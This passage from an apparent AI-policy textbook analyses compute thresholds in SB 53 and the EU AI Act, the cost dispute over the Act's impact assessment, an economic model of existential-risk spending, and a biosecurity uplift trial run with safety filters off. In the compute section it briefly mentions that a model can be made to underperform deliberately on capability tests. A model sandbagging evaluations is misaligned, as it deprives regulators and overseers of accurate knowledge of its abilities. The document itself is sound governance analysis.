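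Either side can cite Newsom's veto. He accepted that the state should act before a catastrophe, but he demanded an analysis that nobody could fully supply, which delayed legislation by a year. But during that year the legislature passed a law he was willing to sign, and the final report contained evidence that had not existed when he rejected SB 1047. The delay would have done much more harm if a serious incident had occurred in the meantime.

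The dispute is easiest to settle for disclosure rules, which are fairly cheap and which a legislature can repeal. Adopting them is one way to take Bardach's option to "learn more". Audits and licences cost more and are harder to undo, so a legislature has better reason to ask for evidence before requiring them. It then has to make sure that its disclosure rules can produce that evidence.

SB 53 may do this only in part. The published frameworks and risk assessments will let outsiders compare developers' practices. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary contains few or no incidents, opponents of further regulation may cite it as evidence that frontier AI is safe. Legislators should then ask how many thefts and near misses the law's definition of an incident left out.

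## Turning a technical measure into a legal threshold: training compute

SB 53 covers AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Legislators based this choice on the finding that models tend to become more capable as their training compute, the number of operations used to train them, increases. Regulators cannot examine every AI model, so they can use a threshold, a measurable value above which a duty applies, to decide where to start.

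### Counting the operations

For the most common kind of language model, a short formula gives a good estimate of training compute:

C = 6ND

The formula C ≈ 6ND estimates training compute, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens (the pieces of text the model learns from). The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve it.

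Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion operations, which is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or six times as much.

A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method. In one of their examples, 370,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at half their top speed comes to about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, 2,600 chips would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days.

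The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%, since developers may have to make them before training ends. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ in good faith could therefore have slightly exceeded 10²⁵.

The next table applies four rules to the two models.

| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What it triggers | 70 billion parameters | 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission guidelines, 2025 | 10²³, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Documentation and a copyright policy | Covered | Covered |
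| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not covered | Covered |
| US Executive Order 14110, 2023 (rescinded) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and test results | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with the main duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework and incident reports | Not covered | Not covered |

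### Where the numbers came from

The US order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations to target future models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) found no model officially reported above that level as of July 2024. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but California's legislators kept the same threshold.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act instead concerns models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations has them. The Act's recitals describe this as an initial threshold that regulators should adjust as algorithms and hardware improve. According to Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, neither the EU nor the US justified the number it chose.

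The Commission did explain how it chose the lowest threshold. One of the Act's recitals treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as general-purpose. The Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of roughly that size, got results from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³, and settled on 10²³. It had first proposed 10²², according to the law firm Slaughter and May. After a public consultation, it dropped several models that academics and non-profits had trained for research, because it considered them unrepresentative of what the Act should cover.

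The eight models also show that a larger model does not necessarily take more compute to train. The largest, with 3.8 billion parameters, used the least compute and falls below the threshold. The smallest, with 600 million, exceeds it because its developer trained it on 11 times as much text.

Anyone can check this reasoning, but it identifies which models were typical in 2025, not the point at which harm begins. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP has the same limitation, since it marked the frontier at the time and nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at that level.

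SB 53's revenue test is presumably meant to spare small companies. The working group had advised against relying on general measures of company size, because small companies such as China's DeepSeek can build influential models. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $70 million, assuming optimistic prices. Investors could easily give a startup that much before it had any revenue, and SB 53 would then exempt it from the main duties.

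### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler, who worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, connect compute to risk in three steps. More compute reduces a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it fails. None of these links is perfect. If the three correlations were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and each step depended only on the one before, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.36. These numbers are invented, but they show why Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

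Supporters of compute thresholds defend them mainly on practical grounds. A developer has to reserve and budget for chips, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins. The companies that rent out the chips can check the total without seeing the developer's code or data. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold, without improving its methods, gets a worse model, whereas it can sometimes fail a capability test by making a model underperform deliberately.

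Early knowledge of a model's training compute is especially useful to a regulator. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, and it may learn this before training starts. A regulator that relied on test results would have to wait until there was a model to test.

Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold only as a first filter to choose which models to examine, and then use evaluations of each model to decide which safeguards it needs. They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before beginning a full risk assessment. As a general rule, they say that cruder measures should trigger duties that are less burdensome and easier to reverse.

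### The case against

In an essay, Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI developer Cohere, calls compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Cohere, which has a commercial interest in which models a law covers, turned the essay into a primer for policymakers, *The Limits of Thresholds*.

Hooker's best-known evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. For example, Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. But this compares only model size, while training compute (C = 6ND) depends on both the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 times as many tokens as BLOOM would use the same amount of compute. Her stronger evidence is that better data and training methods can replace some of the compute.

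She also objected that the laws did not specify what to count. The European Commission has since clarified much of this. Developers must count the compute they use to generate private training data, even data they discard, but not the compute they use for safety tests or failed experiments. They also need not count the compute used to train the "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

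That last exclusion leaves a gap. Suppose a developer uses the 405-billion-parameter model to generate one trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer then trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on ten trillion tokens, including those, which takes 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is about 5 × 10²⁴, half the EU threshold, although the new model has learned from one whose training compute was far above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to get comparable capabilities with much less compute.

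A company that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the larger example model. Modifications rarely reach this threshold. Heim and Koessler put the compute for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) at usually around 1% of the original. The Commission concedes that few modifications may meet its criterion today and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

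Hooker proposes two remedies, an index that combines several measures of risk and a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of the models released each year. The moving threshold would keep the regulator's workload in proportion to the market, but it would cover the same minority of models whether none or all of that year's releases were dangerous.

Heim and Koessler agree with Hooker that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they object that she overlooks the purpose of a first filter. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, while she thought the link was already changing rapidly.

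### What happened next

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported above 10²⁵ FLOP and estimated that there were several more. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted over 30 models at that scale, which is the scale of GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10²⁶. Hooker was right that the meaning of a fixed threshold would soon change. A regulator could still handle 165 notifications, but evaluating that many models thoroughly would be much harder.

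Epoch also estimates that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and less capable OpenAI model, though OpenAI has published neither figure. This fits the conclusion of Bengio and colleagues that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training. It also counts against Heim and Koessler's recommendation to measure only the initial training run, which they made because later training used so little compute. The AI Act counts both, so it accounts better for the shift to post-training.

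The GPT-5 finding is a smaller problem for a low threshold than for a high one. A first filter needs to catch the models that matter, even if it ranks them incorrectly, and a model can use less compute than GPT-4.5 and still be well above 10²⁵. At 10²⁶, the threshold in SB 53, a law could cover an older model and miss its more capable successor.

Efficiency gains have a similar effect. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If its developer had used methods two years newer, it would match a model trained with 5.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP using the older methods, which is more than the 405-billion-parameter model used. The EU threshold would still cover only the 405-billion-parameter model, even though that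 model would be less capable.

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that a model below a training compute threshold may perform like one above it if the user lets it compute for longer on each answer. This has limits, since an old model may be unable to use 100,000 times more computing power. But if the threshold also counted compute used after training, it would depend on how people use a model as well as how its developer made it, so the developer could not know in advance whether its model would exceed the threshold.

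Whether a threshold should fall or rise as methods improve depends on its purpose. To keep covering the same level of capability, the EU would have to lower its threshold from 10²⁵ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. If it wanted to cover only the most advanced models, it would have to raise the threshold to 1.6 × 10²⁶ over the same period, based on Heim and Koessler's report that training compute has grown about fourfold a year. The two results differ by a factor of more than 140. Lowering the threshold makes sense if the worry is a particular danger, such as help with making a weapon, and raising it makes sense if the worry is the unknown abilities of the newest models. The AI Act's definition points to raising it, and the Commission confirms that "high-impact capabilities" do not refer to a fixed level.

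### Comparing the alternatives

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* names four things a threshold could measure: the developer (its staff, for example), the cost of making the model, the model's performance in tests, and its impact, such as the number of users. It advises policymakers to start from the rule's purpose and then apply its three criteria of timing, ease of measurement and verifiability. Verifiability matters because companies that decide for themselves whether a law covers them may ignore it. The report gives an earlier AI rule in New York as an example.

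The EU commissioned research on the same options. According to the European Commission (2025), its Joint Research Centre (JRC) ran a pool of experts from September 2024 to June 2025, and their work informed the guidelines. One study in the JRC's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* examines how to estimate training compute and detect undeclared training runs. Another proposes a capability measure that condenses scores from many existing tests into a few numbers. This should stay useful longer than a cut-off on one test, which can go out of date within months, as FrontierMath did.

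A threshold based on the number of users suits different risks from one based on training compute. JRC's *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* covers harms such as bias, which become systemic when very many people rely on the same model. A user threshold could miss a model that helps someone make a weapon, because one user is enough to cause that harm. Developers of downloadable models may also not know how many users they have.

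The next table scores these options from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) for the minister in the earlier example, who now wants to decide which models developers must get examined. The scores are illustrative judgements based on the arguments above.

| Option | Cheap to measure | Known early | Hard to evade | Fits the risk | Total | Total with fit counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: developers choose which models to examine | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 13 | 15 |
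| Compute alone | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 15 | 17 |
| Capability tests alone | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| Number of users | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Developer's revenue or spending | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 13 | 14 |
| Compute and revenue together | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Compute first, then capability tests | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 14 | 18 |

With equal weights, compute alone comes first. It leads the two-stage option by a total of three points on the first three criteria and trails it by two on fit, so the two-stage option wins if the minister gives fit more than one and a half times the weight of each other criterion. The weight on fit should depend on what developers have to do. Compute alone is good enough if they only have to notify the regulator, because covering a harmless model then costs little. If they need an expensive audit or a licence, mistakes cost much more and the two-stage option's tests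 are worth paying for.

The experts mostly agree on how to use training compute. The working group warned against relying on compute alone and thinks it may work best as a first filter. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), writing for the JRC, recommend reserving the most rigorous and costly safety evaluations for models that pass a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses.

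SB 53's combination of compute and revenue thresholds scores poorly in the table, partly because of the criteria the minister chose. A developer can avoid the main duties by staying below either threshold, which lowers the scores for evasion and fit. But the table has no column for the burden on small companies, and limiting that burden is the best argument for a revenue test. A minister who cares about startups should add that column before rejecting SB 53's approach.

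### How each law can change its number

The US order required the Secretary of Commerce to update its technical conditions regularly, in consultation with the heads of three other departments and the Director of National Intelligence. This was the quickest of the three procedures, but a president can revoke an entire order just as quickly, and a new president revoked this one.

In the EU, the Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold or add other indicators through a delegated act, a type of rule that it adopts itself and that Parliament or the member states can block. It can also designate an individual model below the threshold as a systemic risk if the model appears to be as capable as the most advanced ones, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it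 must supply the evidence and meet its obligations while it waits for a decision. As the most advanced models improve, more developers should be able to make that argument, so the effective threshold can rise even if nobody amends the number. The 10²³ criterion is easier to change because it appears only in non-binding guidelines, which the Commission can revise itself.

California has the slowest procedure, because only the legislature can adopt the updates that the Department of Technology recommends each year. If an amendment takes two years and training methods become three times as efficient each year, developers will need only a ninth of the compute to build a model as capable as those the law was written to cover.

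## Weighing costs and benefits: the impact assessment of the EU AI Act

The AI Act that the European Commission proposed on 21 April 2021 mainly regulated particular uses of AI, such as software that decides which students a school admits, and did not yet include a compute threshold. Commission staff estimated in the accompanying impact assessment that their preferred option would cost businesses €100 million to €500 million in 2025. Three months later, a think tank used figures from the assessment's background study to argue that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years.

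### What an EU assessment must contain

The European Commission's *Guidelines on Impact Assessment* require an assessment to explain what causes the problem, set objectives, and present a range of options with their likely impacts and the people they would affect. The Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) calls for quantifying significant impacts where possible. But departments can choose their own approach, and *Assessing the Quality of European Impact Assessments* (2024) describes the resulting confusion about what a good assessment looks like.

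The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, an internal body of the European Commission, checks each draft impact assessment. Its opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative, and the Commission requires one of the first two before a proposal can go forward for adoption. According to a note on the European Ombudsman's website, the Commission recruits board members for their analytical skills and leaves specialist knowledge to the department that writes the assessment. The board is therefore better placed to notice that a cost estimate has no source than that it is wrong. Some drafts go back more than once. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2026) gave three opinions on the Cloud and AI Development Act, the last positive.

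### The problem, the baseline and five options

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) lists six problems: risks to safety, violations of fundamental rights, authorities without the powers to enforce existing rules, legal uncertainty for businesses, public mistrust of AI, and diverging national laws. Bardach would probably object to the third because it builds a solution, giving authorities more powers, into the definition of the problem.

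In the baseline, the EU would pass no law specifically on AI, but it would continue to revise its product safety rules and encourage voluntary codes. Forecasts of the EU's AI market in 2025 ranged from €32 billion to €66 billion. The Commission thought these might be too optimistic without regulation, because a public backlash could shrink the market. It cited facial recognition, which IBM stopped selling in 2020 after claims of discrimination.

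The staff compared five options with the baseline. The ratings in the table follow the judgements in the assessment's text, where 0 means no better than the baseline, + means partially better, ++ means better and +++ means much better.

| Option | Safety and rights | Legal certainty | Enforcement | Single market | Compliance cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Voluntary label | 0 | 0 | 0 | + | €0 to €3 billion, all voluntary |
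| 2: Separate rules for each sector | + | + | + | + | Not estimated |
| 3: Duties for high-risk AI | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ | €100 million to €500 million |
| 3+: Option 3 plus voluntary codes for other AI | ++ | ++ | ++ | +++ | As option 3, plus voluntary costs |
| 4: Duties for all AI | +++ | ++ | +++ | ++ | About €3 billion |

The Commission preferred option 3+. It rated option 4 higher on safety and enforcement, but judged it disproportionate. External checks would add €1 billion to €3 billion in costs under option 4, compared with about €100 million under option 3. The Commission also argued that most of the extra systems covered by option 4 did not depend on users' trust, so regulating them would bring little benefit. That is plausible for software that schedules factory maintenance. But the Commission rated safety with plus signs, so legislators cannot tell from its ratings how much safety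 they would give up by choosing the cheaper option.

### What the board criticised

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021) rejected the first draft of the impact assessment. It complained that the staff had concentrated on the legal form of the options and said too little about their content. It asked why they had chosen the four prohibited practices, how anyone would reliably identify a high-risk system, what the alternatives were, and whether the fixed costs could keep small companies out of the market.

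The board approved the second draft in March 2021, noting substantial improvements. Its one remaining objection was that the staff had not clearly justified their cost estimates or given the sources. The figures differed greatly from those in the supporting study, and the board rightly asked the staff to explain where and why.

### From hours of work to a cost per system

*Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo et al., 2021) uses the Standard Cost Model, which breaks a legal duty into tasks and prices the time each one takes. The study, by the Brussels think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone, estimates that meeting the robustness and accuracy requirements takes 4,750 minutes of work, which costs €2,533 at €32 an hour. Security testing adds €5,000 and a small share of a data scientist's salary adds €3,200,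 for a total of €10,733.

They did the same for all five of the proposed requirements, and Commission staff then removed some of the costs.

| Requirement | Cost per system in the study | Treatment by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted |
| Documentation | €4,390 | Counted |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because a company needs a working product anyway |
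| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, because the system's user pays |
| Total | €29,277 | €10,780, reduced to €6,000–€7,000 |

The last reduction is for business as usual, the things companies would do without the law. Renda and colleagues also made this reduction, but it lowered their cost per system in 2025 only to €18,629. They had no direct data on what companies already did, so they assumed that a company could avoid at most half the cost and that sectors which use more data were better prepared.

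The study's average system is worth €170,000, so the full cost of €29,277 is 17% of its value. Even at an hourly wage of €64, the cost would rise only to about €40,250, or 24%.

To calculate the total cost for the EU, the team divided the value of the AI market by €170,000, the value of an average system, and multiplied the result by the compliance cost per system. This method assigns a system worth €17 million 100 times the compliance cost of an average one. An article on the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform instead added up development and compliance costs for a small company, without tying them to the market value of AI.

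The Commission estimated the cost of compliance at 4–5% of a system's value, although its figure of €6,000 to €7,000 is closer to 3.5–4%. In a market of €65 billion, the cost would be about €3 billion if the duties covered all AI. The staff then assumed that no more than 5% to 15% of systems would count as high-risk, which reduced the cost to between €100 million and €500 million. They said they could not be precise because legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses. They based the share on little more than the idea that such uses would be exceptional, yet it affected the total more than any other assumption.

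### How the same study produced €31 billion

The higher figure came from the Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, a US think tank that Tech Monitor describes as pro-industry. In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Mueller (2021) predicted that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's reply, suggests that Mueller probably multiplied the study's 17% by all AI investment expected between 2021 and 2025. The arithmetic supports this, since the study's higher forecast for those years adds up to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion. This calculation applies the Act's main duties to every AI system, whereas CEPS had assumed that 10% of systems would be high-risk. It also assumes that companies were not already doing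 anything the Act required.

The next table separates the two assumptions, using the study's yearly totals for the same period.

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Companies already do nothing | With the study's business-as-usual discount |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | €31.3 billion | €24.2 billion |
| 35% | €11.0 billion | €8.5 billion |
| 10% | €3.1 billion | €2.4 billion |

The discount lowers the total by 23%, while reducing the share of systems covered from 100% to 10% lowers it by 90%. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many systems the law would cover. Mueller agreed that this was the main issue, as quoted in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021).

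Mueller told Tech Monitor that the Commission's share was arbitrary and that the sectors on the high-risk list made up as much as 35% of the European economy. He was right that the Commission had little evidence for its figure. But the Act covered specific uses within those sectors. In education, for example, it covered only systems that assess students or control admission. Even if every system in those sectors had been high-risk, the cost would have been €11 billion according to the table, about a third of his headline figure.

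He made a better point about business as usual, asking why the Act was necessary if companies already did what it required. A Commission official replied that safety and fundamental rights could not depend on companies' goodwill. That is a fair reason for a law, but it weakens the case for the business-as-usual discount, since the companies that most need a law are those that don't already take precautions.

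The two sides also disagreed about small companies. Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, calculated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40% of its profits. CEPS thought he had added the highest estimate for setting up a quality management system, €330,000, to the €71,400 annual cost of maintaining it. A company that already had such a system would pay much less. The Commission expected most affected companies to have one, which lowers the average cost but not the cost to a startup without one. The board was concerned about such barriers to entry, and neither side's total cost estimate measures them.

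Both sides also got the timing wrong. The study predicted that the Act would become law in 2022, but its high-risk duties did not apply to anyone before the end of 2025. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, later estimated the cost of complying with the Act at €3.3 billion a year, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*. That is far more than the Commission's range, but well below the €10.9 billion a year that Mueller predicted for 2025.

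### What the assessment never covered

The duties on general-purpose models, including the 10²⁵ threshold, entered the Act during negotiations between Parliament and the member states. Parliament had promised in 2016 to take full account of the Commission's impact assessments, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (EPRS, 2025), but no assessment covered these duties because they were added so late.

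An official could not have filled the gap with the study's cost per system either. If a model cost €200 million to train, compliance would cost €29,277 at the study's figure per system, but €34 million at 17% of the model's value. The first figure leaves out months of expert testing, and the second assumes that testing costs rise in proportion to training costs. An analyst would have needed to make a new estimate, starting by asking developers and evaluators what the tests involve.

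The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, also lacked a full impact assessment. The Commission instead supported it with a staff working document, a shorter analysis that focused on simplification and savings for businesses. The Commission argued that the changes were targeted and technical, and that the standards companies needed to comply were late. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, the Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first group of duties, which covers uses such as recruitment and school admissions, would otherwise have applied six days later, on 2 August 2026.

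Digital rights groups complained that the Commission had weakened protections without properly examining how this would affect the people those protections were meant for. The complaint seems justified, even though the late standards were a problem. If the duties cost between €100 million and €500 million a year, delaying them by 16 months postpones costs of roughly €130 million to €670 million. A full assessment would have compared that saving with the harm that unregulated systems might do in the meantime and the money that companies had already spent on preparing. It could also have considered a shorter delay, or one limited to duties without a finished standard. The Commission had little time, but the board's two reviews of the original assessment had taken only about four months.

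### Why benefits are harder to count

The 2021 assessment gave euro figures for costs but not for benefits. The summary table that the Regulatory Scrutiny Board attached to its second opinion lists "fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights" as "not quantifiable" and greater trust as "not directly quantifiable".

The benefits of testing a hiring system are harder to measure than the hours a company spends on documentation, because nobody can identify the people whom the system would have rejected unfairly without the tests. An analyst would need to know how often such systems discriminate now, how much testing reduces discrimination and how much harm each unfair rejection does. Estimating that harm is partly a value judgement, because discrimination is wrong in itself, apart from the money the applicant loses. The people who benefit may never know it, so they are also less likely than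 companies to answer a consultation.

The European Commission cited one large estimate of benefits, from a study for the European Parliament. The study suggested that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030. But it compared a common framework with separate national rules, so the estimate does not measure the harm that the Act would prevent. Subtracting the compliance costs from it would not give the Act's net benefit.

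### Working backwards from the cost

Break-even analysis, as in the incident-reporting example, avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a rule costs €200 million a year, the low end of the Commission's estimate for option 3 (€100 million for compliance and €100 million for external checks). To break even, the rule would have to lower the yearly probability of a €100 billion harm by 0.2 percentage points, or that of a €10 billion harm by 2 percentage points.

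| Yearly cost of the rule | Reduction needed for a €100 billion harm | Reduction needed for a €10 billion harm |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million (Commission, low) | 0.2 points | 2 points |
| €600 million (Commission, high) | 0.6 points | 6 points |
| €10.9 billion (Mueller, for 2025) | 10.9 points | Impossible |

Breaking even is impossible in the last cell because the rule costs more than the harm. The starting probability sets a similar limit. If a €100 billion harm has only a 0.1% chance of happening each year, a rule that costs €200 million cannot break even by preventing it, however well the rule works. Expert surveys such as the Delphi study can supply a starting probability.

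Most of the harms that the Act's high-risk duties address are smaller and more frequent than catastrophes. If an unfair decision about a job or a loan costs the victim €10,000 on average, a rule that costs €200 million a year has to prevent 20,000 such decisions a year to break even. Researchers could test whether that is realistic by auditing a sample of systems before and after the rule takes effect. That would be much easier than measuring a 0.2-point change in the chance of a catastrophe.

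### Jones's model of spending on existential risk

The same reasoning can apply to the largest harm of all. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much of its income a society should give up to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. In its simplest form, his model chooses the spending per person, x, that maximises

u(y − x) + β(1 − δ(x))V

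Here y is income per person and u is the wellbeing people get from what they have left to consume. δ(x) is the probability of extinction, which falls as spending x rises, V is the value of being alive afterwards, and β discounts the future. Spending should increase until the wellbeing lost by giving up another dollar equals the wellbeing gained from a slightly better chance of survival.

To express V in money, Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much people pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra they accept in wages to take on slightly more. US agencies use about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US income per person. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or 5% to 6% of income. Jones compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, in which he estimates that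 the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

These figures would justify the spending only if it removed the whole risk, so the model must also include how much each dollar reduces the risk. As an invented example, suppose that the risk is 1%, that half of it is avoidable, and that each additional $1,000 per person halves the remaining avoidable risk. The first $1,000 lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000. The second is worth $12,500 and the fifth about $1,560. The sixth is worth about $780, less than it costs, so spending should stop at $5,000.

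Jones does not know the true values, so he tries many combinations. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified even if people care only about themselves and not about future generations. For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year.

The conclusion depends heavily on the starting risk, and experts' estimates of that risk differ by more than a factor of 100. If the risk is 0.01% instead of 1%, the first $1,000 spent in the invented example brings only $250 of benefit, and the best amount to spend falls from $5,000 to less than $1,000.

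The value of a statistical life also may not apply to extinction. Economists infer it from small risks to individuals, and a person who would accept $1,000 for a one in 10,000 risk of death might not accept $100,000 for a one in 100 risk. Extinction would also involve losses that no individual's wage reflects, including the loss of future generations, so the usual figure could be too low.

The model is also better suited to research spending than to regulation. A licensing requirement that delays a useful medical system harms patients' health as well as costing its developer money, and an analyst would have to include that harm in the costs. When one country pays for safety research, the whole world benefits, so each government has a reason to spend less than the model's recommended amount and let others pay.

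The most serious objection is that the spending might achieve too little. In the invented example, the first $1,000 per person is worth spending only if it removes at least one fiftieth of the avoidable risk, and nobody has measured whether safety research or regulation does that. A government could start with a much smaller programme and measure how much it reduces specific dangers, such as the help a model gives to someone trying to make a weapon.

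## From experiments to safeguards: AI and biological weapons

Researchers have begun to measure how much an AI model helps someone trying to make a biological weapon. Developers need these measurements to decide which safeguards a model requires before release, and governments need them to decide what to demand of developers and of the companies that sell synthetic DNA. In the best experiment so far, only nine of 153 people completed the main tasks, so developers and governments have had to make these decisions with limited evidence.

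### Why uplift needs a comparison group

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anyone who can use a chatbot can also search the web and watch instructional videos, so a fair test compares people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. In the largest laboratory trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 69% of the novices with AI completed one basic task, compared with 55% of those without AI, an uplift of about 14 percentage points.

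Testing a model on its own cannot measure how much it helps a novice. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, a non-profit. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, and the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Novices who took the test with AI help scored 28%. They may have used weaker models, but the gap suggests that novices perform much worse with a model's help than the model does alone.

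### The trial

Most earlier studies with human participants tested planning on paper, including one that RAND researchers published in 2024 as a red-team exercise (in which people play the attackers). Hong and colleagues instead had novices do laboratory work. They recruited people around Boston, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without instruction on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

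The researchers used AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. The trial therefore tested what the models could contribute, not how well the companies' safeguards worked.

The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant in the full sample. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it.

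### What the trial could not rule out

So few participants succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. If AI had really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, about 12% of the AI group, or nine or ten people, would have finished. The researchers calculate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting such an effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller effect, such as a rise from 6.6% to 9.9%.

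The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed with the internet alone, about 28% would succeed with AI, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 52%. The model gives an 86% probability that AI helps at all. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than the main result would have been with more successes.

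A minister may take "no significant difference" to mean that AI does not help, or "1.4 times" to mean that it does, so an analyst should report the interval with either statement. Given the interval, a very large effect is unlikely for these models and tasks, but a doubling is still possible.

The success rates also don't show how often a real attacker would succeed. The researchers supplied the materials and the laboratory, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project, so a real attempt would be harder. But participants could not study at home and had only eight weeks, while a determined person could take longer.

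The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. Each had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues report that the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

### Models that no longer make the same mistakes

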